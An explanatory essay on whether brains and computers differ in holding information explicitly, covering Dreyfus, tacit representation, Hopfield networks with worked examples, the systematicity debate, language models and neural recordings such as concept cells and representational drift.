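The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, partly with his brother Stuart, built an influential case against artificial intelligence on the difference between skills and facts. As Spitzer sets out the argument, intelligence requires understanding, and understanding requires a background of common sense, which adults have because they have bodies, deal skilfully with the physical world and grow up in a culture. The Dreyfus brothers held that this background consists of skills, which depend on whole patterns rather than rules, so nobody could write it down as a set of facts. Since they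 thought computers could use only what programmers could represent as facts, they concluded that computers would never be intelligent.

Dreyfus's example is choosing a present. Somebody walking through a shop on the way to a dinner party may stop to consider a bunch of flowers but not 20 cans of tuna. The thought of giving tuna never occurs to them, so they don't have to work through a list of unsuitable presents to reject it. A programmer could add a rule against tuna, but would then need another for roach traps, and exceptions to these rules, such as one for a host who collects canned fish.

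The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a related view by building machines. Earlier mobile robots used their sensors to construct a model of their surroundings, and a central processor reasoned about the model and the robot's goals before choosing a movement. These robots worked well in tidy, specially prepared rooms but badly elsewhere. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes robots with several layers of control, each of which connected sensing to action on its own. They had no central model of the world or of their own goals, yet they coped better with ordinary, changing surroundings. Brooks recognized that the layers might be called implicit representations, but he disliked the idea because they differed too much from what his colleagues meant by "representation".

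Crickets seem to work in a similarly economical way. A female cricket has to pick out the song of a male of her own species from other sounds, locate it and go to it. The roboticist Barbara Webb found that she does all this with a single special-purpose mechanism, whereas an engineer might build a separate component for each task and a route planner to connect them. A tube in her body transmits sound at the frequency of her species' song, so she needs no separate stage for recognising it. Each burst of song makes her turn and walk briefly, and because the male repeats his song, she can correct her course at the next burst. Clark concluded that she manages without anything really worth calling an internal representation.

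Spitzer replies that these cases count only against explicit representation. The cricket has no stored description of the song or map of the route, but her body and nerves have a structure that enables her to find a mate, much as the calculator's circuit enables it to add. Spitzer would say the same of Brooks's layers. Dreyfus was right that nobody could list common sense, but a system can represent something tacitly without listing it. Engineers should therefore try to build machines that acquire know-how, perhaps by changing their own structure as brains do. This was a fair reply in principle, but when Spitzer published it in 2016 she could not point to a machine with anything like general common sense.

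Language models have since provided one. These are large artificial neural networks that learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Programmers did not give current models a rule for choosing dinner party gifts, but if somebody asks what to take, a model will suggest flowers or wine. It can also explain why 20 cans of tuna would be odd, and when they might make a good joke.

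The models are consistent with Dreyfus's premise that intelligence requires common sense, since they have a great deal of it. They also lend some support to his view that nobody could list common sense in advance. The Cyc project's staff have been trying to do so since 1984 and have entered millions of facts and rules by hand, but they have not produced anything as versatile. However, Dreyfus distinguished too sharply between skills and facts. A model that has learned the custom of giving presents from countless examples can also generate sentences that describe much of it when prompted.

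His premise that computers can use only what programmers have represented as facts and rules was false. A language model runs on ordinary processors, but no programmer writes its weights. Training adjusts them so that the network responds to whole patterns, much as he said skilled people do.

The premise about bodies is harder to judge. Models trained only on text have no bodies, yet they give sensible advice about dinner parties. So a machine can have much of the common sense that people talk about without having a body. Dreyfus could reply that the models got this common sense from text written by people with bodies. That is probably true, but it is weaker than his original claim, which is still defensible for skills that people seldom write about. People cannot learn to ride a bicycle just by reading about it, and engineers who want a robot to fold shirts generally train it on recordings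 of movements or let it practise. Dreyfus was closer to the truth about culture, since training on what people have written is a way of learning from a culture.

### Whether know-how is representation at all

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that "tacit representation" misuses the word "representation". In *Tacit representation and its problems*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, he describes the idea as resting on a close link between what a system is disposed to do and what it supposedly represents. But almost everything is disposed to do something. Grush (2008), reviewing the book, summarises the argument as being that representation would then be nearly everywhere, and scientists would lose nothing by speaking of dispositions instead.

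This rests on a test that Ramsey calls the job description challenge. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, explains that a state counts as a representation only if its content helps to explain how the system works. Ramsey applies the test to a gun's firing pin, which is there to pass on the effect of pulling the trigger and does so reliably. Saying that the pin represents the trigger's movement adds nothing to the explanation that the trigger moves the pin and the pin sets off the round.

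Spitzer defends tacit representation using two conditions from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A representation must carry information about something, and it must have the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but does not represent it, because it has no such function. Spitzer argues that a calculator's circuit carries information about how to add and that its designers gave it this function. But the firing pin carries information about the trigger and also has a function, so these conditions seem too permissive. It is also unclear what "information about how to add" means. Dretske was thinking of states that vary with something in the world, as a fuel gauge varies with the level in the tank, but the adding circuit stays the same whatever numbers the user types.

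Ramsey goes further and doubts that most of modern cognitive science, including work on neural networks, needs representations. This is much less convincing. He accepts that a system represents the world if it reasons with an internal model of it, because otherwise its success would be a mystery. Sprevak points out that neuroscientists and people who build neural networks offer the same kind of explanation, for instance when they cite the activity of cells that respond to edges to explain how someone finds the edge of a table. Grush adds that tacit representation is an issue for both conventional computer programs and networks, and thinks the brain may do some tasks with representations and others without.

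Ward (2026) suggests that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can help to bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. A thirsty person's state may lead them to walk to the kitchen, ask a waiter or search for coins, and it is useful to explain all three by saying that the state is directed at getting a drink. The cricket's mechanism would probably not qualify, because it produces little more than turning and walking in response to a song.

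The outcome of this dispute matters for the philosophy of mind, but it makes little difference to the comparison between brains and computers, because if a calculator's know-how is only a disposition, a cyclist's may be too. Cummins avoids the question by using the phrase "inexplicit information" for information that a system can have without representing it.

### Inexplicit information in ordinary computers

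According to P1, computers hold information explicitly. No computer could hold all its information that way, for a reason that Lewis Carroll presented in 1895 as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts two premises but will not accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down the rule that links them. When he does, the tortoise asks for another rule for applying the first, and so on for ever. A computer that needed a stored rule for following each of its stored rules would never get started, so some of its parts must work correctly without consulting a stored rule. Steiner notes that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two of the firmest defenders of the view that thinking is the manipulation of explicit symbols, accepted that some rules must be part of the hardware.

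A laptop playing a song depends on such know-how at every stage. The file contains explicit numbers, but the method for turning them into sound is in the music player's instructions. Those instructions are explicit for the processor but not for the player. The processor's ability to carry them out is built into its circuits, and nothing reads it there. The instruction being executed may implicitly indicate that the player has reached the second verse. The song will be audible only if there is air in the room.

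Brains may still differ from ordinary computers in how much information they hold explicitly. Programmers like to give each item its own token because they can then inspect, copy or change it without disturbing anything else. Brains evolved without having to meet the needs of programmers. But this is a difference of degree, and the degree can vary between levels of the same machine. Finding inexplicit know-how in a brain is therefore no reason to deny that the brain is a computer.

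A defender of the popular argument can appeal to facts and memories instead of abilities. Adding and playing chess are things a machine does, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the ability to do them lies in how it works. But a computer would normally store a face or a telephone number in a record of its own. The more serious version of P1 is that a computer must keep such records separate, while a brain can store thousands of them in the same connections.

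## Distributed representation, or many memories in one set of connections

An artificial neural network can store many memories in the same connections and still recall them one at a time. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that does this with a rule simple enough to work through by hand. His model has the same mathematics as a physicist's model of a magnet. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, partly for this work.

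### Storing two memories in eight units

Each unit in the network has one of two values, + or −, which count as +1 and −1 in calculations. A memory is a pattern of values across all the units. Suppose a network of eight units has to store these two memories:

- A = (+, +, +, +, −, −, −, −)
- B = (+, +, −, −, +, +, −, −)

Every pair of units shares a connection, whose weight is the product of the two units' values in A plus the product of their values in B. Units 1 and 2 have the same sign as each other in both memories, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 = 2. Units 1 and 3 have the same sign in A but opposite signs in B, so their weight is 1 − 1 = 0. Units 1 and 7 have opposite signs in both memories, so their weight is −1 − 1 = −2. Each further memory adds its own product to the weight. A unit has no connection to itself, since this would only help to keep it at its present value.

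The rule is a version of Donald Hebb's idea that connections between cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. Once the network has its 28 weights, it no longer needs the lists of pluses and minuses.

To recall a memory, each unit multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total as its new value. Suppose the network starts from A with unit 1 wrong, at (−, +, +, +, −, −, −, −). Unit 1 has non-zero weights only with units 2, 7 and 8, which are 2, −2 and −2. Its input is therefore (2 × 1) + (−2 × −1) + (−2 × −1) = 6, so it switches to +. The same calculation for every unit gives:

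| Unit | Starting value | Weighted input | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | 6 | + |
| 2 | + | 2 | + |
| 3 | + | 6 | + |
| 4 | + | 6 | + |
| 5 | − | −6 | − |
| 6 | − | −6 | − |
| 7 | − | −2 | − |
| 8 | − | −2 | − |

The new values are exactly A, and further updates change nothing. The error in unit 1 weakens the inputs to units 2, 7 and 8, but not enough to reverse their signs. If the network starts from B with unit 1 wrong, the same 28 weights restore B.

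In this example, all the units update at once. Hopfield's units update one at a time, at random moments, because he saw no evidence that neurons across the brain are synchronized. The result here is the same either way.

Hopfield also explained why such a network settles. He defined the energy of a state by multiplying the values of each pair of units by the weight between them, adding the results and reversing the sign. The energy of A is −24, while A with unit 1 wrong has an energy of −12. If the weight between any two units is the same in both directions and the units update one at a time, every change of value lowers the energy. The network has only 256 possible states, so the changes must eventually stop. The stored memories are like the bottoms of valleys, and a faulty version of a memory is like a ball on the slope above.

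### Fragments, damage and confusion

A processor needs an address to fetch a byte, but this network can find a memory from part of its content. If we know only that units 1 and 3 are both +, we can hold those two fixed and set the other six to 0, and one update fills in the rest of A. Knowing only units 1 and 2 would not be enough, because both are + in both memories, so units 3 to 6 would receive no input. Hopfield's example is a reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory of this type could retrieve the whole reference from "Wannier" and the year, and an ideal one could do so even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

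People also recall things from fragments, but this is only weak evidence that their memories are distributed. A conventional program could keep A and B in a list, compare the fragment with each, and return the closer match.

If a fault destroys the bytes that hold A in the list, A is lost but B is unaffected. If a fault instead cuts the network's connection between units 1 and 2, unit 1's input in the example falls from 6 to 4, which is still enough to correct the unit. The cut weakens recall of B by the same amount, so both memories become slightly less reliable but neither is lost. Hopfield found that in larger networks, errors increased slowly as more connections failed.

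The network could still recall memories without the exact strengths of its weights. When Hopfield replaced every weight in a network of 100 units with +1 or −1, according to its sign, the network made about as many errors with 9 memories as it had made with 12 before the change. He also removed one direction of each connection, since a real neuron may send signals to another without receiving any back. This caused more errors, but the network still settled into stable states.

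Other networks can be more fragile. In *Mind, Body, World*, Dawson (2013) describes how he and two colleagues trained a network on a logic problem and then removed its 16 hidden units, the ones between input and output, one at a time. Some units were much more specialised than others, and removing one of these caused a more severe and more specific loss. Training therefore does not guarantee that a network will spread information evenly across its units.

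Similar memories also interfere with each other. Hopfield stored eight memories in a network of 100 units and made one resemble another. When the two differed in 30 units, the network usually kept both. When they differed in 20, it usually kept them apart but distorted them, and when they differed in 10, it often merged them into one.

Unlike a computer reading an intact file, a network can produce a pattern that nobody stored in it, because some of its stable states are not memories. Reversing every sign in A gives another stable pattern, since the product of two values stays the same when both are reversed. In a network of 30 units with five memories, Hopfield found that about 85% of random starting points led to a memory or its mirror image. Another 10% led to stable patterns with no obvious meaning.

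### How many memories fit

Hopfield's simulations suggested that a network of N units could hold about 0.15N memories before recall became badly unreliable. *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) calculated a limit of about 0.138N for random patterns in very large networks. Just below that limit, about 1.5% of the units in a recalled pattern are wrong. Recall with no errors requires fewer than about N/(2 ln N) memories, where ln is the natural logarithm.

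For 1,000 units, these formulas give a capacity of 138 memories with about 15 wrong units in each, or about 72 memories without errors. The network would need 499,500 weights. A plain list of the 138 patterns would take only 138,000 bits, so the network does not save space. Later versions of the model can store far more memories.

A full disk cannot store a new file, but the old files remain intact. In a Hopfield network, adding too many memories eventually makes all of them irretrievable because they interfere with one another. Hopfield's remedy was to limit the weights to a small range, such as −3 to 3. New memories then gradually erase old ones, so the network can recall only the recent ones.

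### Distributed does not mean inexplicit

In a local representation, each item has its own part of the memory. Pineda (2018), in *A Distributed Extension of the Turing Machine*, follows the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton in calling a representation distributed if many units help to represent each item and each unit helps to represent many items. According to Dawson, the philosopher Tim van Gelder found that some authors use the word more loosely, to mean only that an item occupies several units, which is also true of a word in a text file. Van Gelder preferred a stricter sense, in which different items share the same resources, and recognised that this sharing is a matter of degree.

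The eight-unit network is distributed in the strict sense. Every weight is a mixture of A and B, so while the network is idle, memory A has no token of its own and is inexplicit. When the network recalls A, its units take on the values (+, +, +, +, −, −, −, −). This pattern is an explicit representation, because it is physically distinct from the pattern for B and another part of the system could use it immediately. It is also distributed, since each of the eight units takes part in both patterns. Even Steiner's strict definition allows explicit representations to share parts in this way.

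Inexplicit information can also be local. In a calculator, for example, the information about how to carry a 1 is built into a specific part of the circuit. Dawson argues that neither the contrast between explicit rules and implicit knowledge nor the one between local and distributed representations reliably separates symbol-processing models of the mind from neural networks. He notes that people often treat the two contrasts as similar.

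P2, the premise that brains hold information implicitly, spread over many connections, combines these two contrasts into one. A brain could store a face across thousands of synapses and still produce an explicit pattern of activity whenever the person thinks of that face, though only recordings from brains can show whether this happens.

A memory stored this way can still be read. Somebody who had only the 28 weights, and did not know the storage rule, could run the network from all 256 starting states, updating one unit at a time, and it would always settle on A, B or one of their mirror images. This is a counterexample to C2, the conclusion that nobody can read a brain's contents from its structure, but a very limited one. A brain has far too many possible states to try, and anyone who recovered the patterns would still have to find out what they stood for.

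### A distributed memory on a laptop

A laptop could store the 28 weights in 28 consecutive bytes, starting with the weight between units 1 and 2, then the weight between units 1 and 3. Each weight would then have an address from which the processor could fetch it, but neither memory would have one. A program can delete a file by changing only the file's bytes or the record of where they are, but to delete A from the network, it would have to subtract A's contribution from all 28 weights.

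So the laptop holds the weights explicitly and the memories inexplicitly. Similarly, the instructions of the chess program in Cummins's argument were explicit only for the interpreter that ran them. A Hopfield network on a laptop is a counterexample to the serious version of P1, which was that a computer must keep its records of things like faces and telephone numbers separate.

The laptop really does recall the pattern, even if one objects that it only imitates a distributed system. If the pattern stands for a telephone number, somebody who types in a fragment gets the real number back. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about parallel machines, which do many things at once, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 article very critical of neural networks. They note that a conventional computer can simulate such a machine, and that the computer's algorithm should then count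 as parallel, although the hardware carries out one instruction at a time.

Pineda thinks there is a more fundamental difference. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and in the standard model each symbol belongs to only one word. Items in a distributed representation overlap, so Pineda concludes that the standard model cannot fully capture distributed representations, and he proposes an extended one. But he acknowledges that neural networks normally run as programs on ordinary computers, and that Turing machines and neural networks can simulate each other. The difference he describes is in how a system arranges its information at one level, and an ordinary computer can support either arrangement.

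Engineers can also do the reverse and build explicit symbols out of a distributed network. Lizée (2022), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Brain*, represented each symbol as a random pattern of activity among 10,000 simulated neurons and trained the network to restore a pattern from a noisy version, much as Hopfield's network does. He used these patterns to build a toy computer with its own programming language, and tested it with programs such as digit-by-digit addition. Because all of this ran on a conventional computer, the system had explicit bits at the bottom, distributed patterns above them and explicit symbols at the top. Whether it is explicit or distributed therefore depends on the level being described.

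### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units are better models of thinking than programs that manipulate symbols. It became popular in the 1980s, partly because such networks tolerate damage and learn from examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a system of conventional symbols can also tolerate damage if its memory spreads each symbol over a large area. Their main objection was that networks do not explain why someone who can think one thought can also think certain others.

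Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity, and they contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the phrase for saying that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were ready to bet that animals generally don't either. It would be odd if an animal could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but never one of a triangle larger than a square.

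They explain systematicity by saying that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. If the thought that John loves Mary consists of symbols for John, loving and Mary in a certain order, a mind that can build it can also build the thought that Mary loves John by putting the same symbols in a different order.

A network need not work like this. In the eight-unit network, A could stand for the thought that John loves Mary and B for the thought that Mary loves John, and an engineer could store A without B. Using smaller features, such as "John as lover" and "Mary as loved", does not help by itself, because "John as lover" would be no more closely related to "John as loved" than to any other feature.

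Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that an engineer could deliberately give a network both thoughts, but then connectionism would not explain why all minds are systematic. They also accepted that an engineer could build a symbol system out of a network. The network would then only run the symbol system, as a laptop's circuits run its programs, and the symbols would still explain the thinking.

This dispute bears on the popular argument about brains and computers. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that brains are made of networks, but if they were right, brains also contain explicit symbols. P2 would then be false if it means that brains hold nothing explicitly.

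### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that distributed patterns can have parts, though the parts don't sit side by side like words in a sentence. His method uses one pattern for each person or thing and another for each role it can play. Suppose John is (1, 1), Mary is (1, −1), the lover role is (1, 1), and the loved role is (1, −1). The roles can use the same numbers as the people because they enter the calculation separately.

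To put John in the role of lover, multiply each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1). Mary in the role of loved is (1, −1, −1, 1). Adding these together gives the pattern for the whole thought:

- John loves Mary: (2, 0, 0, 2)
- Mary loves John: (2, 0, 0, −2)

The second pattern is built in the same way from the same people and roles, but with the people swapped. No unit stands for John in either pattern, but simple addition is enough to identify the lover. Adding the first two numbers and the last two separately gives (2, 2) for the first thought, which is twice John's pattern, and (2, −2) for the second, which is twice Mary's. Taking differences instead of sums identifies the person who is loved. A network that works this way can represent both thoughts if it can represent either.

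Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still thought Smolensky's scheme did not work. He and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin had argued earlier that only something actually present can have effects. The word "John" is present whenever someone writes "John loves Mary", but John's pattern is not present in (2, 0, 0, 2) in the same way, so the scheme might describe a structure of symbols without containing one.

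This seems too strict. If two connections add the first two numbers and two more add the last two, the rest of the network can respond differently depending on who the lover is, even though John has no separate token.

Fodor has a better case when he asks why minds are always systematic. Smolensky showed that a network can be systematic, but someone still has to choose the right patterns and operations. Symbols don't completely solve the problem either. A programmer could write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Both theories have to explain how brains become systematic, and learning is an obvious candidate.

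### What trained networks can do

In 1988 there was little evidence that a network could learn to be systematic from examples, but language models have since provided a lot. A current model can track who loves whom in a story about people with invented names, and describe what would change if two of them swapped places, even though nobody gave it one slot for the lover and another for the loved.

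Dawson also mentions an objection by Robert Hadley, who argued that people can often follow a rule as soon as they hear it. A network that has to learn each rule by gradually adjusting its weights can't do this so quickly. But a language model can follow a new rule in a prompt, such as avoiding the letter e in its answer, while its weights stay the same, though it does this imperfectly, as people do.

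The models can do this partly because, although what they learned in training is spread over their weights, they also keep a separate pattern of activity for each word or piece of a word while they work on a text. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* notes that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are closely related to Hopfield's. When a transformer processes a word, it compares that word's pattern with the patterns for other words in the text and combines the most relevant ones. Mathematically, this is much like one step of recall in a later version of Hopfield's network.

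The two ways of holding information can differ in how systematic they are. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4, then one of the best models, could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but often failed to name her son when given her name. Its training text had presumably stated the fact mostly in one direction. This looks like the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. However, the failure was in recalling learned facts, and models had little trouble reversing a fact that was in the prompt. People have similar trouble reciting the alphabet backwards, though they can still think both that M comes before N and that N comes after M.

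Mathematics is a harder test, because a formal proof allows no approximate answers. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it on 20 November 2026, found with the company's language model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

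Lean text is about as explicit as information can be. Every symbol has its own place and a fixed meaning, and the checker rejects a step if the symbols are in the wrong order. For example, "2 divides 6" is true and "6 divides 2" is false, so a system that confused the roles of the two numbers would make little progress. Yet Claude's ability to write Lean is stored in weights, where no theorem needs a place of its own. A system can therefore store what it has learned in distributed form and still use explicit symbols very precisely.

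Fodor could answer that training had built a symbol system inside the network, or that Claude relied on the symbols it had already written down, as a mathematician relies on paper. Either may be partly true. Dawson reports that researchers found standard rules of logic inside some much smaller trained networks. But if training can build a symbol system in a network, learning can supply the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionists lacked.

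## What recordings from brains show about encoding

To find out whether a group of neurons holds information explicitly, neuroscientists usually test whether a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough to read it. They multiply each neuron's activity by a fixed weight, add up the results and count the answer as "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. This is a strict version of Kirsh's measure, which grades explicitness by how much computation a reader needs. Limiting the reader to a weighted sum makes biological sense because, as DiCarlo and Cox (2007) point out in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, a single neuron could compute such a sum in one step, with the strengths of its synapses as the weights.

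### When a weighted sum fails

Suppose two neurons are each either active (1) or silent (0), and the answer to a question is "yes" only if their states differ. The two states determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them, with weights w1 and w2, can give it by being greater than a threshold T exactly when the answer is "yes". When both neurons are silent, the sum is 0 and the answer should be "no", so T must be at least 0. When only one is active, the sum is w1 or w2 and the answer should be "yes", so each weight must be greater than T. Because T is at least 0, w1 + w2 is then also greater than T, which gives "yes" when both neurons are active, even though their states are the same.

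A third neuron that is active only when both of the others are active solves the problem. Its state is x1·x2, and the sum x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The third neuron adds no information, because the other two fully determine its state. It only puts the information into a form that one more neuron can use. By this measure, adding the third neuron makes the answer explicit.

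Miller and Fusi (2013) describe the same problem for an animal that has to learn which pictures belong together. If A goes with A′ and B with B′, and each cell responds to only one picture, no weighted sum of the cells' responses can pick out the correct pairs. Adding one cell that distinguishes A′ from B′ only when the first picture was A is enough to make this possible.

### From the eye to the temporal lobe

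Recognising a face poses a similar problem on a much larger scale. The human eye has about 100 million light receptors, and about a million cells carry their signals to the brain. Each change in the position, angle or lighting of Joe's face produces a different pattern of activity in those cells. DiCarlo and Cox picture all of Joe's patterns as a curved surface in a space with one dimension for each cell, and all of Sam's as another. The two surfaces don't meet, so the eye's signals contain enough information to tell the men apart. But the surfaces are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled together, and a weighted sum can only make a flat cut through the space, so it can't separate them. DiCarlo and Cox write that the retina "implicitly contains" the information.

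The inferior temporal cortex is at the end of the pathway that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung and colleagues (2005) found that as little as 12.5 milliseconds of activity from about 100 randomly selected cells in this area in monkeys was enough to identify an object and its category. The readout also worked when the object changed position or size, even for objects new to the readout. According to DiCarlo and Cox, weighted sums of the cells' activity did almost as well as more complicated readouts. Weighted sums failed on an equally large simulated population of cells from V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

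So in less than a third of a second, the visual system turns information that is present but hard to use into information that a single further neuron could use. Cells with only moderate tolerance for changes of view can together make both Joe's identity and his position easy to read, so the system doesn't need a cell that responds to Joe whatever the view. DiCarlo and Cox argue that such cells would throw away useful information about where he is and which way he is facing.

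### Cells for people and places

Some human cells respond to a particular person almost regardless of the view. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from people with epilepsy whose surgeons had put electrodes deep in the temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. One cell fired in response to many photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but not to other famous faces. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells.

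A newer study gives a better idea of how common they are. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) first showed 17 patients between 100 and 150 pictures, six times each, to find pictures that made cells respond. They then recorded from 1,415 units, each a single neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name of what the picture showed.

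The patients then learned a story that linked up to 12 of the pictures, and retold it from memory. Concept cells in the hippocampus and the amygdala, two structures deep in the temporal lobe, fired more in the five seconds before the picture they respond to came up on the screen, while the patient was still trying to recall it. Nothing on the screen could have caused this, so a brain can produce a distinct pattern of activity for a person when somebody only thinks of that person, much as the eight-unit network takes on pattern A when it recalls A.

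More than one cell probably responds to each person. Niediek and colleagues recorded about 80 units per patient, out of many millions in those regions, and would almost never have found a cell for a given picture if the brain had only one. A cell that responds to one picture out of 150 probably also responds to things that nobody showed the patient. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) show a cell that fired for Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. The code is sparse, meaning few cells respond to any one thing, but it is not strictly local.

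Other researchers have suggested that some of these cells respond to visual features that similar faces share. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study behind this suggestion showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response, and that the cells took 438 milliseconds to respond, which is late for visual perception. Quian Quiroga is defending his own discovery, but the cells that respond to written names support him, since the words "Halle Berry" look nothing like her face. Other cells may still respond to shared visual features.

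Concept cells also seem to respond to a person the same way regardless of what is happening to that person. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, told patients two different stories about the same person or place. Nearly all the responding cells reacted the same way to both, so the team could decode who or what the story was about but not which story it was.

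Place cells are the best-known counterpart in other animals. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971 that some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a certain part of its enclosure. A computer can estimate where the rat is from recordings of a few dozen of these cells. The rat's position is explicit even though the cells are not arranged like a map of the room, since neighbouring cells do not generally stand for neighbouring places.

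Place cells and concept cells behave differently during sleep. When a rat sleeps, its place cells often fire again in the order in which the rat visited the corresponding places. Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells also became active together again during deep sleep, but not in the order of the story. The patients still recalled about 94% of the items in the right order the next morning, so their brains had stored the order somehow, but it was not explicit in the firing of these cells during the night.

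### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Few cells in the prefrontal cortex clearly represent one thing. This region at the front of the brain is important for planning and for keeping things in mind. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Many cells responded to combinations, so a cell might fire for one picture only if it came second, and only in one version of the task. Such responses look disorderly, and researchers had tended to pass over them in favour of cells that were easier to describe.

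Rigotti and colleagues found that the population carried information about every relevant aspect of the task. They could still decode an aspect, such as which picture came first, after removing each cell's individual preference for it from the data, because the cells' responses to combinations of aspects also carried that information.

Mixing increases the number of rules that a weighted sum of neurons can produce. The two neurons in the example have four joint states, so there are 16 possible rules for assigning "yes" or "no" to each state. A weighted sum of the two neurons can produce all of these except "the neurons are in different states" and its opposite, "the neurons are in the same state". With the third, mixed neuron, a weighted sum can produce all 16. The number of possible rules doubles with every additional state, so an animal that has to learn new rules in varied situations benefits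 from having many different mixtures. When the monkeys made mistakes, this variety collapsed, which suggests that they needed it for the task.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that some prefrontal cells must serve more than one task. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could serve only one task, two or three tasks would occupy the whole area, but monkeys can learn more than that.

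The information in these prefrontal cells is distributed in van Gelder's strict sense, but it is not implicit, because a weighted sum of the cells' activity can recover it. It therefore does not fit P2, the premise that brains hold information implicitly, spread over many connections.

### The same information in different cells

A byte in a computer stays at its address until a program moves it, but the group of neurons that encodes a location can change over days. Yaniv Ziv, Mark Schnitzer and colleagues (2013) used a tiny microscope to follow hundreds of cells in the hippocampus of mice that repeatedly visited a familiar track. Only about 15–25% of the cells that encoded a location on one day also did so on any other given day. Those cells usually encoded the same location both times, and there were enough of them for the researchers to decode the mouse's position weeks later. This slow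 turnover is called representational drift.

In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues tracked cells in the part of the mouse cortex that handles smell. A readout that could identify odours on the first day did little better than chance after a month, though the cells still responded distinctly to each odour.

In 2025, Jason Climer, Daniel Dombeck and colleagues tested whether place cells drifted because the mice's surroundings were changing in ways researchers had missed. They put mice in a virtual maze where they could control the sights, sounds and smells, and the place cells still drifted. The most excitable cells changed least. There is little comparable evidence for people. Niediek and colleagues found that concept cells responded to the same pictures nearly 24 hours later, but a day is too short to show a change that takes weeks.

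Some drift may make no difference to the rest of the brain. Suppose a downstream neuron gives two cells equal weight. If their activity when the animal is in a certain place changes over a month from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3, the sum is still 4, and the downstream neuron is unaffected. This can't fully explain cases where a fixed readout stops working, as it did for smells. The downstream connections presumably keep adjusting there as well.

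An operating system also moves data around, and it updates a table so that programs can still find the data. Nobody has found such a table in the brain, and the brain may not need one if the neurons that read the information change along with the cells that encode it. Drift makes it harder to decode brain activity with a decoder fitted months earlier, but the information remains explicit, since a suitable weighted sum of the cells' activity can still recover it on any given day.

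### Decoding by an observer and use by the brain

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks findings like these show much less than they seem to. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), he objects that when neurons are said to "encode" something, this usually means that the experimenter can decode it, and the brain may not decode it at all.

Cells in the heart fire faster when a person runs faster, so an observer could decode running speed from them, but nobody says that the heart represents running speed. In *Neural coding*, a reply to his critics, Brette (2019) asks them to explain why the same kind of correlation should count as a code when the cells are in the brain. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016) similarly objects that researchers who use brain scans tend to treat the experimenter as the receiver of the brain's signals, when the receiver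 that matters is the rest of the cortex.

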